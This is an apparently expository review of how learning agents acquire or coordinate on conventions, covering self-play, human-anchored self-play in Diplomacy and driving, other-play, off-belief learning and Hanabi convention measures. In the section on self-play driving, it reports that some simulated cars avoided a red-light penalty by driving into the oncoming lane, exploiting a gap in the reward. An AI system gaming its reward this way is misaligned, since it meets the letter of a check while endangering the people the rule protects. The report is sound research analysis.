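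The theorem doesn't establish how many observations a learner needs. On the circular road, an ideal equilibrium learner could identify the convention from one car, while this method needs two observations to be certain. The proof also assumes that the dynamics always converge and that the equilibria involve no randomisation. It doesn't cover the neural networks used in the experiments.

### Traffic, language and a stag hunt

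In the first experiment, ten agents moved around a grid of roads, each seeing only its own surroundings. An agent earned 1 for reaching its goal and lost 5 for hitting another agent. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained 20 separate groups by self-play. Some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and an agent from one kind of group did badly in the other. They then trained new agents and put each into an established group with nine others. Twenty observations, two for each member, were enough for observationally augmented self-play to learn the group's convention. Cloning from the same 20 observations didn't produce a competent driver.

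The second game had a speaker, a listener and three landmarks. Only the speaker was told which landmark was the goal, and it could send one of 20 symbols to the listener, which had to move to the goal. A language for this game assigns a different symbol to each landmark, so there are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 possible languages. Speakers and listeners from separate training runs couldn't communicate. Cloning was enough to train a speaker but failed badly for listeners, even with hundreds of observations. Listeners trained with observationally augmented self-play did well with relatively few observations.

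The difference between speakers and listeners narrows premise 2. A speaker chooses one of 20 symbols for each of three landmarks, which gives 8,000 possible policies. Of these, 6,840 are workable languages, so knowing that the group plays an equilibrium rules out little, and a speaker can simply memorise three symbols. A listener also has to know how to reach each landmark from anywhere on the map, but it can learn that by practising in the simulator, so it needs the observations only to learn what the symbols mean. An equilibrium learner saves the most data when the arbitrary part of a convention is small and the rest follows from the game.

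The third game was a stag hunt on an 8 × 8 grid. Either agent could collect plants worth 1 each, or both could step on a stag at the same moment and earn 5 each. Agents trained by self-play never learned to hunt together, because hunting isn't worthwhile while the partner is still learning. To create a group of hunters, the researchers changed the rewards during training so that plants were worth nothing and hunting alone earned a little. New agents given a moderate number of observations of these hunters often learned to hunt under the original rewards. They earned more than pairs that had trained together without observations, while cloned agents again did poorly.

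These experiments test new states and a new group, but not a new game, because the simulator had the same payoffs and rules as the test. The partners were also artificial agents that had already settled on a convention, so it was safe to assume that the group was playing an equilibrium.

### Observing actions without their circumstances

Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020) point out in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* that it can be hard to collect observations that pair each action with the full situation that prompted it. For example, a French driver arriving in England can see that cars keep left without knowing what each driver saw in the mirror.

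The method keeps the self-play and cloning terms and adds a third, which uses a list of the group's actions without the situations in which they were taken. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the group's actions from the learner's, and the learner is trained to make them hard to distinguish. This pushes the learner to use each action about as often as the group does.

The frequencies of a group's actions can alone rule out many policies. With two possible actions in each of ten equally common situations, there are 1,024 possible policies. If the group waits in two of the situations and goes in the other eight, only 45 policies match its frequencies, compared with 252 if it waits in five. Frequencies rule out the most policies when the group uses a few actions most of the time.

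But frequencies can't show which action belongs to which situation. In the 20-symbol game, a list of messages would reveal the three symbols in use, which reduces the 6,840 possible languages to six. If each landmark is the goal equally often, all six would produce the same frequencies. Seeing the symbols for two different landmarks would then settle the language, since the third symbol must belong to the third landmark.

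Tucker and colleagues found much the same pattern in a game in which one agent directs another to a target. They supplied 4,096 unpaired messages and between zero and six paired examples. With zero or one pair, the unpaired messages weren't enough to resolve the ambiguity. With two to four, their new method did significantly better than observationally augmented self-play and cloning. In another test, a network had to learn an existing network's code for images of handwritten digits. Without pairs, it reproduced the code's overall layout but assigned the wrong digits to the parts of the code.

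In each of the three experiments, the new method did as well with some number of pairs as the other methods did with twice that number. However, a short list of actions can do harm, because the learner may copy patterns that are in the list only by chance. If the list contained a single action, the discriminator would push the learner to take that action in every situation.

### Diplomacy with human players

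People are a harder test than agents that have already converged. In Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe. They move at the same time and can rarely win without others' help. In the "no-press" version they can't talk, so they have to signal and interpret intentions through their moves.

An earlier agent called DORA learned no-press Diplomacy from scratch by self-play, computing an approximate equilibrium on every turn. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports that DORA became superhuman in a two-player version, but played poorly in the full game with anyone except copies of itself. An equilibrium strategy is safe against any opponent in two-player games of pure conflict, but that guarantee doesn't hold when players also need to cooperate.

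Bakhtin and colleagues built an agent called Diplodocus, which learns by self-play but pays a penalty for departing from human habits. They first cloned a policy τ from human games, known as the anchor. Each simulated player then tries to maximise

$$u_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) - \lambda\, D_{KL}(\pi_i \,\|\, \tau_i),$$

where *uᵢ* is its expected reward and *D*_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far its policy is from the anchor. The divergence is zero when the two are identical. With a very large λ, the player just imitates people. With λ at zero, it ignores them and looks only at the reward.

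No single λ fits every player, so Diplodocus models the others as a mixture of types, some who stay close to the anchor and some who calculate more. It uses a small λ for its own moves, which lets it respond to human habits without copying all of them.

The 200-game tournament had 62 human participants. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. With seven players in a game, a player of average strength would score about 14%. The agents included DORA and BRBot. BRBot had learned a best response to cloned human play.

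| Agent | Training | Average score (± one standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play anchored to human play | 27% ± 4% |
| Diplodocus-Low | The same, with a weaker anchor for one type of player | 26% ± 4% |
| BRBot | Best response to cloned human play | 23% ± 4% |
| DORA | Self-play from scratch | 13% ± 3% |

Human data clearly helped, since both versions of Diplodocus scored about twice as much as DORA. The comparison with BRBot bears more directly on equilibrium learning. BRBot also knew the payoffs and had a model of human play, but it didn't assume that the other players were responding to one another. Its score against people was too close to those of Diplodocus for the tournament to show which was better. The gap was wider in games among artificial agents, where the two versions of Diplodocus scored 29% and 28% and BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues think BRBot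 relied too much on mistakes that the clone makes and people usually don't.

Another agent began self-play from a policy cloned from human play but was not penalised for departing from it. In the games among artificial agents, it scored 15%, barely more than DORA's 13%, and its predictions of human moves got worse during training. The theorem about starting points therefore seems to help little in a game like Diplomacy, where the learner needs to be kept close to human play throughout training.

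The Diplomacy results show that anchored self-play can work with people, but the anchor came from a large collection of human games, so they don't show that the method needs little data. In 2022, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues applied human-regularised search to Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) cites that work and Diplodocus as cases where anchoring improved coordination with people, then measures how much human data an anchor needs.

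### Driving without human data

Recent driving research gives some idea of what self-play can learn without human recordings. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025) describes a policy trained on 1.6 billion kilometres of driving in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy set new records on three driving benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of continuous simulated driving between incidents. *SHRED* (2026) extends the approach to cars, pedestrians and cyclists that train together, each with its own rewards and ways of moving.

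These policies didn't have to discover every convention themselves. Cornelisse and colleagues count nine individually tuned terms in Gigaflow's reward. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, used a similar reward on a map of Tartu in Estonia. Among other things, that reward penalises crossing the line at a red light or driving against a lane's direction, so the reward and the map together determine which side of the road to use.

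Sisask and colleagues left the convention of giving way to traffic on the main road out of the reward. They set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts in which a car on the main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if both kept a constant speed. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of encounters and the car on the side road in 41%. Hiding the stop lines from the cars changed the outcome in only one encounter.

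The cars had solved the coordination problem without following the local rule. Human drivers in Tartu would expect the side-road car to wait. As in the earlier example of junctions with unconnected payoffs, the cars can avoid a collision whichever one waits, so the goal of avoiding collisions does not favour the human convention in self-play.

This result comes from fairly small networks, about a tenth the size of Gigaflow's. Gigaflow did far better on the same benchmarks, with almost no stop-sign violations. But it is hard to tell how much of its stop-sign compliance came from self-play, because Sisask and colleagues found the description of Gigaflow's reward at stop lines inconsistent and couldn't be sure what it included.

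Because of a gap in the reward, some of their cars also avoided the red-light penalty by moving into the oncoming lane, where there was no line to cross. If the engineer gets the payoffs slightly wrong, then, an equilibrium of the simulated game can be a poor guide to what people do.

### Half an hour of human driving

Cornelisse and colleagues used a much simpler reward of 1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They trained policies on about 63 years of simulated driving and anchored some of them to models trained to imitate human drivers. For the main test, they put one trained car among vehicles that replayed recorded human trips. They also tested SMART, a leading imitation model that predicts traffic movements.

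| Method | Human driving used | Collisions the car caused | All collisions | Left the road | Trips completed without incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% | 96.7% |
| Anchored self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% | 94.1% |
| Anchored self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 96.8% |
| Anchored self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% | 97.3% |
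| Imitation (SMART) | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% | 37.9% |
| Imitation (SMART) | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% | 65.4% |

With 30 minutes of recorded human driving, the anchored car caused about one eighteenth as many collisions as the imitation model. Most of that advantage came from practice in the simulator, since self-play with no human data had already lowered the collision rate to 2.1%. Adding the recordings lowered it further to 0.7%.

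The benefit of the anchor also depends on the measure. With an anchor made from thirty minutes of data, the car caused two thirds fewer collisions but left the road more often, and the share of trips without incident hardly changed. With an anchor made from ten minutes of data, that share fell.

Anchoring made the remaining collisions less serious. About 23% of the collisions the unanchored car caused involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 2% for an anchored car. The anchored cars also took longer, at 64 time steps per trip instead of 38. Cornelisse and colleagues report, from a qualitative look at videos, that the anchored cars kept larger gaps and gave way more at junctions. An experiment like the one in Tartu, counting which car gives way, would show whether the cars had also learned the local rule from the anchor.

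Half an hour of driving is little data for imitation learning, but at ten recorded steps a second it comes to about 18,000 observations, whereas 20 were enough in the grid world. The simulator also took its roads, starting positions and destinations from real traffic, so the learner had more information about human driving than the half hour alone provided. Much of what it learned from the anchor seems to have been ordinary driving style, which involves many more details than a choice between left and right.

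The replayed vehicles are a weak substitute for people because they follow their recorded paths whatever the trained car does. Cornelisse and colleagues also trained some cars directly against such recordings. These cars caused collisions in 0.2–0.3% of tests with replayed traffic, fewer than the anchored cars, but did worse in traffic consisting of copies of themselves. A good score with replayed vehicles can therefore reflect skill at avoiding cars that never react. On the 200 hardest scenarios, the anchored cars' collision rate rose to 2.1–2.8%.

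Other studies have found similar gains in how closely the cars resemble human drivers. In *SPACeR*, Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025) anchored self-play to a large imitation model instead of a small clone. Realism rose from 0.710 to 0.741 on a standard measure that compares features such as the cars' speed and spacing with recordings of human drivers. The imitation model itself scored 0.766. Training it required far more than half an hour of data, so this result doesn't bear on premise 2.

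Wang and colleagues tested whether anchoring leads separate training runs to the same conventions. They adapted a policy from Boston to Singapore five times and paired cars from different runs. At the best point in training, these mixed pairs and cars from the same run both succeeded about 94% of the time. They credit the common human anchor, but the Singapore map and the common starting policy could also have contributed. A fair comparison would repeat the pairings with unanchored runs. Cars trained on the Singapore map without any human policy reached their goals about 99% of the time, but their realism levelled off between 0.65 and 0.70, compared with about 0.76 for the anchored cars.

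### When people are not playing an equilibrium

The most serious objection to equilibrium learning is that people may not be playing any equilibrium of the game in the simulator. They make mistakes, and they care about things the engineer left out of the reward. Some human practices aren't equilibria of the stated payoffs, as in the booby-trap game.

Anchoring deals with part of this problem by changing what counts as an equilibrium. In a one-off decision, the policy that maximises the Diplodocus objective is

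$$\pi(a) \propto \tau(a)\, e^{u(a)/\lambda},$$

where *u*(*a*) is the expected reward for action *a*. The learner starts with the human probabilities and shifts them towards actions that pay better. An action that people often take remains fairly likely even if the simulator gives no reason for it.

Suppose the anchor in the two-driver game goes left 90% of the time, because people occasionally make mistakes. With λ = 1, the only equilibrium is for both drivers to go left about 96% of the time. The anchor determines which convention they follow, and the payoffs reduce their mistakes by more than half. With λ = 0.1, there is a second equilibrium in which both drivers go right more than 99.9% of the time, so self-play can settle on the wrong convention if the pull towards human behaviour is too weak.

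The payoffs can also correct an anchor in situations the data don't cover. At the one-lane bridge, the clone of B held its ground only half the time, although B's payoff is 1 higher for holding its ground than for backing off. With λ = 1, an anchored learner in B's position would hold its ground 73% of the time, often enough that A does better to wait. The learner would do this without having seen anyone barge in, as long as the situation came up during self-play.

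But λ is a guess about how far people depart from the modelled payoffs. Diplodocus allows for uncertainty about λ by modelling several types of player, though the researchers still had to choose the types. An anchor can also keep a policy too close to the observed behaviour. *TerraZero* (2026), which describes a driving simulator for self-play without demonstrations, criticises an earlier anchored method for tying behaviour to the recorded trips and limiting what self-play can discover. When Wang and colleagues strengthened the pull towards their Boston policy, the cars became more realistic in Singapore but reached their goals less often.

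The choice of λ matters even more in a new game. In Duffy and Fehr's experiment, most players abandoned X when the stag hunt became a prisoner's dilemma, where Y earned 10 points more than X in any single round. Suppose a learner's anchor comes from the stag hunt, with X at 99%, and the learner considers only the current round. It would predict that people still choose X about 97% of the time if λ is 10 points, but less than 1% of the time if λ is 1 point. Both values fit the stag hunt recordings, because the anchor already reproduces them.

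## Coordinating with a stranger when there is no data

The learners in the last section needed at least a few recordings of the group they were joining. Two self-driving cars from different manufacturers may meet on a narrow road with no recordings of each other and no time to learn. Their problem is zero-shot coordination, which means working well with an independently trained agent at the first meeting.

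Hu and colleagues treat coordination with a stranger as a problem for the agents' designers. In their version, several companies are building agents that will have to work together in games nobody can list in advance. The companies may agree on a learning rule, which is a procedure for turning any game into a policy, but not on the policy itself. Each company then trains its own agent, and the agents meet once, with their policies fixed. This rules out agreeing to "keep left", which is a policy. Self-play is a learning rule they could agree on, but a poor one, because separate training runs settle on different sides of the road.

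The restriction has an effect only if the companies share no names for the actions. Otherwise the learning rule could include "pull lever 3". *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026), which tests language models on games like these, removes shared names by shuffling the lever numbers separately for each player. Without shared names, the agents also lose any focal point that depends on a label or a common culture.

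The economists Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller studied a similar problem in 1990, in which players repeat a coordination game without a common language for describing their actions. The players must first match by chance, and can then treat the match as a precedent.

### Other-play and the lever game

The learning rule that Hu and colleagues propose is other-play. It differs from self-play in one respect: each agent trains with a partner that has the same policy but randomly different names for things. Let Φ be the set of relabellings that leave the game unchanged, such as swapping left and right for everyone in the two-driver game. Other-play looks for the policy that maximises

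$$J_{OP}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)),$$

where *J* is the average reward, π¹ and π² are the two players' parts of the policy, and φ is a relabelling drawn at random from Φ.

Suppose two strangers each pull one of ten levers, and earn 1 if they pull the same one. With no way to tell the levers apart, they can only choose at random, and they earn 0.1 on average. Suppose instead that one of the levers is worth only 0.9. Agents trained by self-play agree on one of the other nine and earn 1 in training. But relabelling the levers without changing their rewards can turn any of those nine into any other, so under other-play, agents with that policy match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is the only one with its reward, so no such relabelling moves it, and agents that pull it earn 0.9 every time.

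Mixing the two doesn't help. An agent that pulls the odd lever with probability *q*, and otherwise picks one of the nine at random, gets an average reward of 0.9*q*² + (1 − *q*)²/9, which is highest when *q* is 1. The odd lever would still be the best choice if its reward were only 0.12. *Equivariant Networks for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2022) reaches the same answer by requiring the policy itself to treat interchangeable levers alike. The best such policy pulls the odd lever, because it is the only one that isn't interchangeable with the others.

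Choosing the 0.9 lever is right only if the partner reasons the same way. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* compares this case with ad hoc teamwork, where an agent must work with whatever teammates it finds. If those teammates came from separate self-play runs, none would pull the 0.9 lever, and the best response would be to pick one of the other nine at random.

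In the two-driver game, other-play can do no better than pick a side at random, since left and right are interchangeable. If both drivers could also slow to a crawl and pass safely for a payoff of 0.8, other-play would choose that, giving up some reward to avoid needing a convention.

### A test in Hanabi

Most research on zero-shot coordination uses the card game Hanabi. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of 2, 3 and 4, and one 5. In the two-player game, the players each hold five cards facing outwards, so they see their partner's hand but not their own. They try to build a stack in each colour from 1 up to 5, and score a point for every card they add, up to 25.

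On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight tokens to give a hint. A hint points out every card of one colour or number in the partner's hand. Discarding a card, or completing a stack with a 5, recovers a token. Players lose one of three lives when they play a card that doesn't fit, and the game ends when all three are gone. Because tokens are scarce, experienced players give their hints extra meaning, so a hint of "green" might also mean "play this card now".

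The five colours in Hanabi are interchangeable, so Hu and colleagues shuffled their names during training, a method they called other-play. Without it, agents trained by self-play averaged 23.97 points with their training partners and 2.52 with agents from other runs. In one pairing, an agent hinted at the fifth colour to mean "discard your first card", and its partner took that as "play your second card". Other-play raised the average across runs to 15.32. When agents were also trained to predict whether each card was playable, that average rose to 17.65 without other-play and 22.07 with it.

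Twenty members of a board game club also each played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had averaged 20.99 with agents whose training differed from its own only in the random seed, so scoring well with such partners doesn't guarantee that an agent can play well with people.

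Shuffling the colours does not eliminate all arbitrary conventions. One other-play agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". This convention is the same for every colour, so other-play does not prevent it.

### Ties that other-play cannot break

*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* shows that other-play can lead separate runs to incompatible policies, even in very small games. In its two-stage lever game, two players each pull one of two levers, see what the other pulled, and pull again. In each round they gain 1 if they match and lose 1 if they don't.

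The players have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can coordinate the second round either by both repeating the lever they pulled or by both switching to the other one. Either plan earns 0.5 on average, because the first round produces a match half the time and the second is then certain to earn 1. Swapping the names of the levers doesn't turn one plan into the other, so other-play rates them equally and different runs can settle on different plans.

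If one player repeats and the other switches, a match in the first round guarantees a failure in the second, and the average falls to −0.5. If runs settle on each plan equally often, independently trained pairs earn 0 on average, the same as they would by ignoring the first round.

The paper's remedy is a tie-breaker. Each designer trains several policies, scores them all with the same randomly initialised neural network, and keeps the highest scorer. This version is provably optimal when designers can share a learning rule but no labels, and it came close to the theoretical best in two small games. But the designers have to agree on the random seed for the scoring network, which is as arbitrary as agreeing to drive on the left. The paper concludes that the formal problem no longer captures the aim of zero-shot coordination, since its best solution still relies indirectly on an arbitrary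 convention.

The paper's alternative is to let designers share only high-level ideas, not code, parameters or seeds. A preference for simple policies would count as such an idea, and could justify repeating a lever that worked. The paper acknowledges that the boundary between an idea and a detail is vague.

Ordinary differences in code may matter less than this suggests. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) built 22 versions of other-play that varied in details such as the network and the learning-rate schedule. They dropped the 11 that did badly even with their own training partners, and paired agents from the rest in a cooperative game called Yokai. Pairs from the same version averaged 4.89 points, and pairs from different versions averaged 4.85. The test covers only one game, and a single team chose all the variations. Agents from two teams that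 understood other-play differently could still coordinate less well.

### Off-belief learning

Other-play blocks conventions that depend on interchangeable labels. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) aims to block the rest by controlling what an agent infers from its partner's behaviour.

They illustrate the method with a game now known as Cat and Dog. Alice can see whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob can't. Alice moves first. She can end the game for a reward of 1, signal to Bob for free by turning a lamp on or off, or pay 5 to remove the barrier that hides the pet. Bob can then give up for 0.5 or guess the animal, which earns 10 if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice and Bob share all rewards and costs.

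Using the lamp earns the most if both players know the code. But "on for cat" and "on for dog" are equally good codes. Each self-play training run settles on one at random, so agents paired from separate runs earn 10 about half the time and lose 10 otherwise.

An off-belief learner treats the past and the future differently. To interpret what has already happened, it supposes that everyone acted according to some fixed policy π₀. To plan ahead, it supposes that everyone will follow the new policy it is learning, π₁. If π₀ is completely random, the reasoning goes as follows:

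1. Bob sees the lamp on. A random Alice would light it as often for a dog as for a cat, so he still thinks each is equally likely. A guess is worth 0 on average, so he gives up and takes 0.5.
2. If Alice has removed the barrier, Bob can see the pet. He guesses correctly and earns 10, whatever he assumes about her.
3. Alice can predict both responses. Using the lamp is worth 0.5 to her, ending the game is worth 1, and removing the barrier is worth 10 − 5 = 5. She removes the barrier.

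No step requires a choice between equally good codes, so separate runs reach the same policy, and their agents earned 5 when paired. An older approach, cognitive hierarchies, starts by having the learner assume that its partner will also act at random in the *future*. Alice would then expect Bob to act at random even after seeing the pet. Removing the barrier would be worth about −4.8 to her, so she would end the game for 1.

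For a general statement, let *h* be a possible full history of the game and *o* the part of it that the learner has seen. The learner values its position as

$$\text{value}(o) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid o, \pi_0)\; W(h, \pi_1).$$

Here *P* is the probability of each full history, given what the learner has seen and assuming everyone has followed π₀ so far. *W* is the average reward if everyone follows π₁ from then on. Hu and colleagues prove that each π₀ leads to exactly one π₁ once the designer fixes how random the choice of actions may be. As that randomness shrinks, a random π₀ leads to the best "grounded" policy, which uses the facts that actions reveal but doesn't read any action as a code.

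This policy may not be an equilibrium of the game, since it ignores what real partners' choices reveal. Designers can recover some of that information by repeating the procedure, using the level 1 policy as the new π₀ for level 2, and so on. A level 2 agent that sees its partner pass up a promising move infers that the partner knows a reason to avoid it. If the policy eventually stops changing from one level to the next, it is approximately an equilibrium.

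Hu and colleagues compared these levels with other methods in Hanabi, using average scores out of 25. The last column shows the score when paired with an agent trained to imitate human games.

| Method | With itself | With other runs | With a human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
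| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Two players can score 20.92 points in Hanabi without any conventions, as the level 1 agents did. These agents already knew the colour and number of over 60% of the cards they played. The later levels add only about three points when agents play with copies of themselves, and a similar number when they play with the human clone.

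Off-belief learning relies on players taking turns. In the two-driver game, both choose at once, so there are no earlier moves to interpret, and the method is the same as self-play and can settle on either side. Hu and colleagues suggest treating one player as moving first, without the other seeing the move. The second driver assumes that the first followed π₀. If π₀ is random, she has no reason to prefer either side. If π₀ keeps left 90% of the time, she keeps left, and so does the first driver, who expects her to. But a π₀ like that would have to come from observing drivers, or from a designer who already knew the local rule.

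### When the group already has a convention

Other-play and off-belief learning mostly work by avoiding arbitrary conventions, so neither helps an agent identify the convention a group already has. Suppose a group has always pulled the same lever, one of the nine that pay 1. An other-play agent joins, pulls the 0.9 lever and earns nothing. It could have earned 1 if it had seen a single group member pull a lever. In Cat and Dog, a level 1 Bob who joins an Alice with an established lamp code gives up every time and receives 0.5, although following the code would earn 10.

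A richer game may favour some conventions over others, and an agent can then reason its way to one that other people also use. But which convention it reaches depends on how it reasons. In Hanabi, other-play consistently produced agents that used number hints to tell a partner to play a card, whereas the higher levels of off-belief learning rely more on colour hints. Agents trained with level 4 off-belief learning averaged 23.76 points with one another but only 14.46 with an other-play agent. They averaged 21.78 with an agent that Hu and colleagues had steered towards colour hints by changing its rewards.

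### Measuring conventions play by play

Two studies from autumn 2026 compare the conventions of off-belief agents with those of human players. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari introduced the measure in *The Convention Gap* (2026). For every card a player plays in Hanabi, they calculate the probability that it will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see.

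Suppose hints have narrowed a player's card down to red or blue and to 2, 3, 4 or 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3, so only the red 2 or the blue 4 will fit. The player counts the copies he can't see: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one each of the blue 2 and 5, and two of the blue 4. Three of these eight would fit, so the literal probability of failure is 5/8.

The convention gap is the average of these probabilities minus the share of plays that actually failed. For *N* plays, where play *i* has literal failure probability *p̂ᵢ* and *yᵢ* is 1 if it failed and 0 otherwise,

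$$\text{convention gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat p_i - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} y_i.$$

If five plays have failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, the average is 40%. If one of the five fails, the actual failure rate is 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points.

Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap tends to zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. So when the first two conditions hold, a positive gap means that the partner's choices revealed something more. It doesn't show how much they revealed or prove that the two had a convention, since a partner who tends to point out playable cards also produces a gap.

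| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | 16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | 19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.68 |
| Human pairs | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.16 |

The human figures come from 425 games by 155 players on a public website, hanab.live. People took bigger literal risks than any of the agents, and those risks usually succeeded. But Level 5 agents average about 24 points a game, while these human games averaged 18.5, so the gap in risk-taking does not measure skill.

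### Where people and agents agree

Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, divide the same plays by situation. In the most common situation for level 5, an agent plays a card immediately after its partner gives a hint about the card's colour. The hint doesn't include the card's number, so if it carried only its literal meaning, these plays should fail 41.1% of the time. They fail 0.8% of the time, a gap of 40.3 points. The human gap in the same situation is 40.9 points.

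Level 5 agents and people thus seem to follow the same rule, that a colour hint marks a card as playable. The agents learned it without human data, starting from random play and a simulator. When the game itself makes a convention useful, repeated reasoning can therefore lead a learner to much the same convention as a human community. The colour-hint rule accounts for about three quarters of level 5's total gap. In the situations where people and agents both use conventions, people were not significantly closer to level 5 than to level 2.

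Such a convention lowers scores with a partner who doesn't follow it. When level 5 agents played with level 1 agents, their failure rate on cards played straight after a colour hint rose from about 1% to 13.3%. These mixed pairs averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 averaged by pairs of level 1 agents. How people play also depends on their partner. In older recordings of people playing with rule-based agents, Fukushima and colleagues found a human gap of 24.1 points when the agent reasoned about intentions both to choose its own hints and to interpret the human's. The gap was 6.2 points with an agent that did neither.

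To measure how much the conventions helped, Fukushima and Puphal also prevented level 5 agents from using them. When the agents could not respond at once to a colour hint, their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, and they made many of the blocked plays a turn later. Blocking the eight situations that contributed most to the gap all at once lowered the score by 1.84 points, whereas the losses from blocking them one at a time added up to only 0.77. The agents could evidently convey the same meaning in several ways, so the size of a gap is a poor guide to how much a convention helps.

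### The hints that agents never learned

Most of the remaining human advantage comes from hints that point to one card to signal another. Players call the best-known version a finesse. For example, suppose nobody has played a 1 yet and a player learns from his partner's hint that he holds a 2. If he assumes that hints mark cards he can use soon, he may infer that he also holds the 1 that must be played first. By agreement, he looks for it in a particular position.

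When a partner had just given a colour hint about a different card, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5 agents. After number hints, the gaps were 41.1 and 10.3. The clearest cases were 193 human plays in which no hint had ever touched the card and the partner had just hinted at the colour of another one. Going by the literal content of the hints, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. People are rarely in this situation, and level 5 agents almost never are. A second collection of 1,858 games from the same website showed the same excess.

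Fukushima and Puphal suggest that the way off-belief learning builds its levels may rule out hints about one card that refer to another. Each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. If the level below never gives such hints, nothing leads the next level to interpret them that way. Adding more levels doesn't seem to explain the human pattern. In an analysis they had specified in advance, no mixture of the five levels reproduced it.

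The comparison doesn't show that people reason better about the game, because the agents worked out their conventions alone, while the people mostly learned theirs from others. The community on hanab.live publishes a system of conventions, including the finesse, and teaches it to newcomers. Pairs with only one game together in the data, whose members each appeared in at most two of the games, still had a gap of 22.1 points. Many of them may have been strangers, but they had probably learned the same rules beforehand, which zero-shot coordination forbids. The comparison also doesn't show what two untaught people would do.

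### What clones of human players keep

If people learn these conventions from one another, a machine might learn them by copying. In an appendix, Fukushima and Puphal test this with behavioural cloning. They trained one clone on 1,700 human games and a control clone on a similar number of games played by level 5 agents.

The human clone learned the common convention. When it played its newest card straight after a colour hint, its gap was 59.9 points, slightly above level 5's 56.8. But after a colour hint about a different card, its gap was −5.7 points, compared with 61.3 for people. The clone had also learned that players sometimes play a newest card that no hint has touched, but not when they do so. Its gap on those plays was −32.0 points, compared with 48.8 for people, and 95.5% of the clone's plays failed.

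The control clone kept most of the pattern of the agents it copied, so the method works at this scale for conventions that come up often. The situations that the human clone handled badly are rare in its training data, where each kind of play with an untouched card makes up only about 1%. More data helps at least when copying level 5, since a clone trained on 20,000 games reproduced its source almost exactly. The human clone's failures therefore don't show that a clone trained on 100,000 human games would fail in the same way.

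The test also put the human clone at a disadvantage. Two copies of it scored zero in every game they played together, so Fukushima and Puphal measured it with a level 5 partner instead. A level 5 agent doesn't give finesses, which are hints at one card that tell the partner to play another, so even a perfect copy of an expert human would misread its hints. Some of the collapse on indirect hints may therefore come from the pairing rather than the cloning. The control clone didn't have this problem, because its partner used the conventions the clone had learned. A fairer test would give the human clone a human partner, or replay positions from human games and see which card it chooses.

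Even so, the experiment fits the earlier point about coverage. A clone does well where demonstrations are plentiful, and off-belief learning does well where the game itself favours a convention. Neither method learned the finesse, which is rare and arbitrary.

### Agreeing on a target during the game

Other-play leaves agents with nothing to coordinate on when every option is equivalent. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) presents MATE, a method that gives agents something to coordinate on that arises during the game. It is based on how people use their gaze to settle on an object together.

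Each agent in MATE has an attention map, which records how much weight its network gives to each part of the scene. At each step, the agent also receives its partner's map from the previous step. Training includes an extra reward for attending to the objects the partner will attend to next. Only objects that matter to the task count, so agents can't earn this reward by agreeing on an arbitrary patch of background. The agents also train with other-play, which stops them from favouring a fixed colour or position.

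In the simplest test, two agents must choose the same one of five cards. They can point at cards for seven steps before each makes a private choice. Agents trained by self-play always matched their training partners, but matched agents from other runs only at the chance rate of one in five. Other-play agents matched both groups only at chance. MATE agents matched their training partners 87.2% of the time and strangers 82.3% of the time. Removing other-play, the partner's attention map or the restriction to relevant objects reduced matching with strangers to chance.

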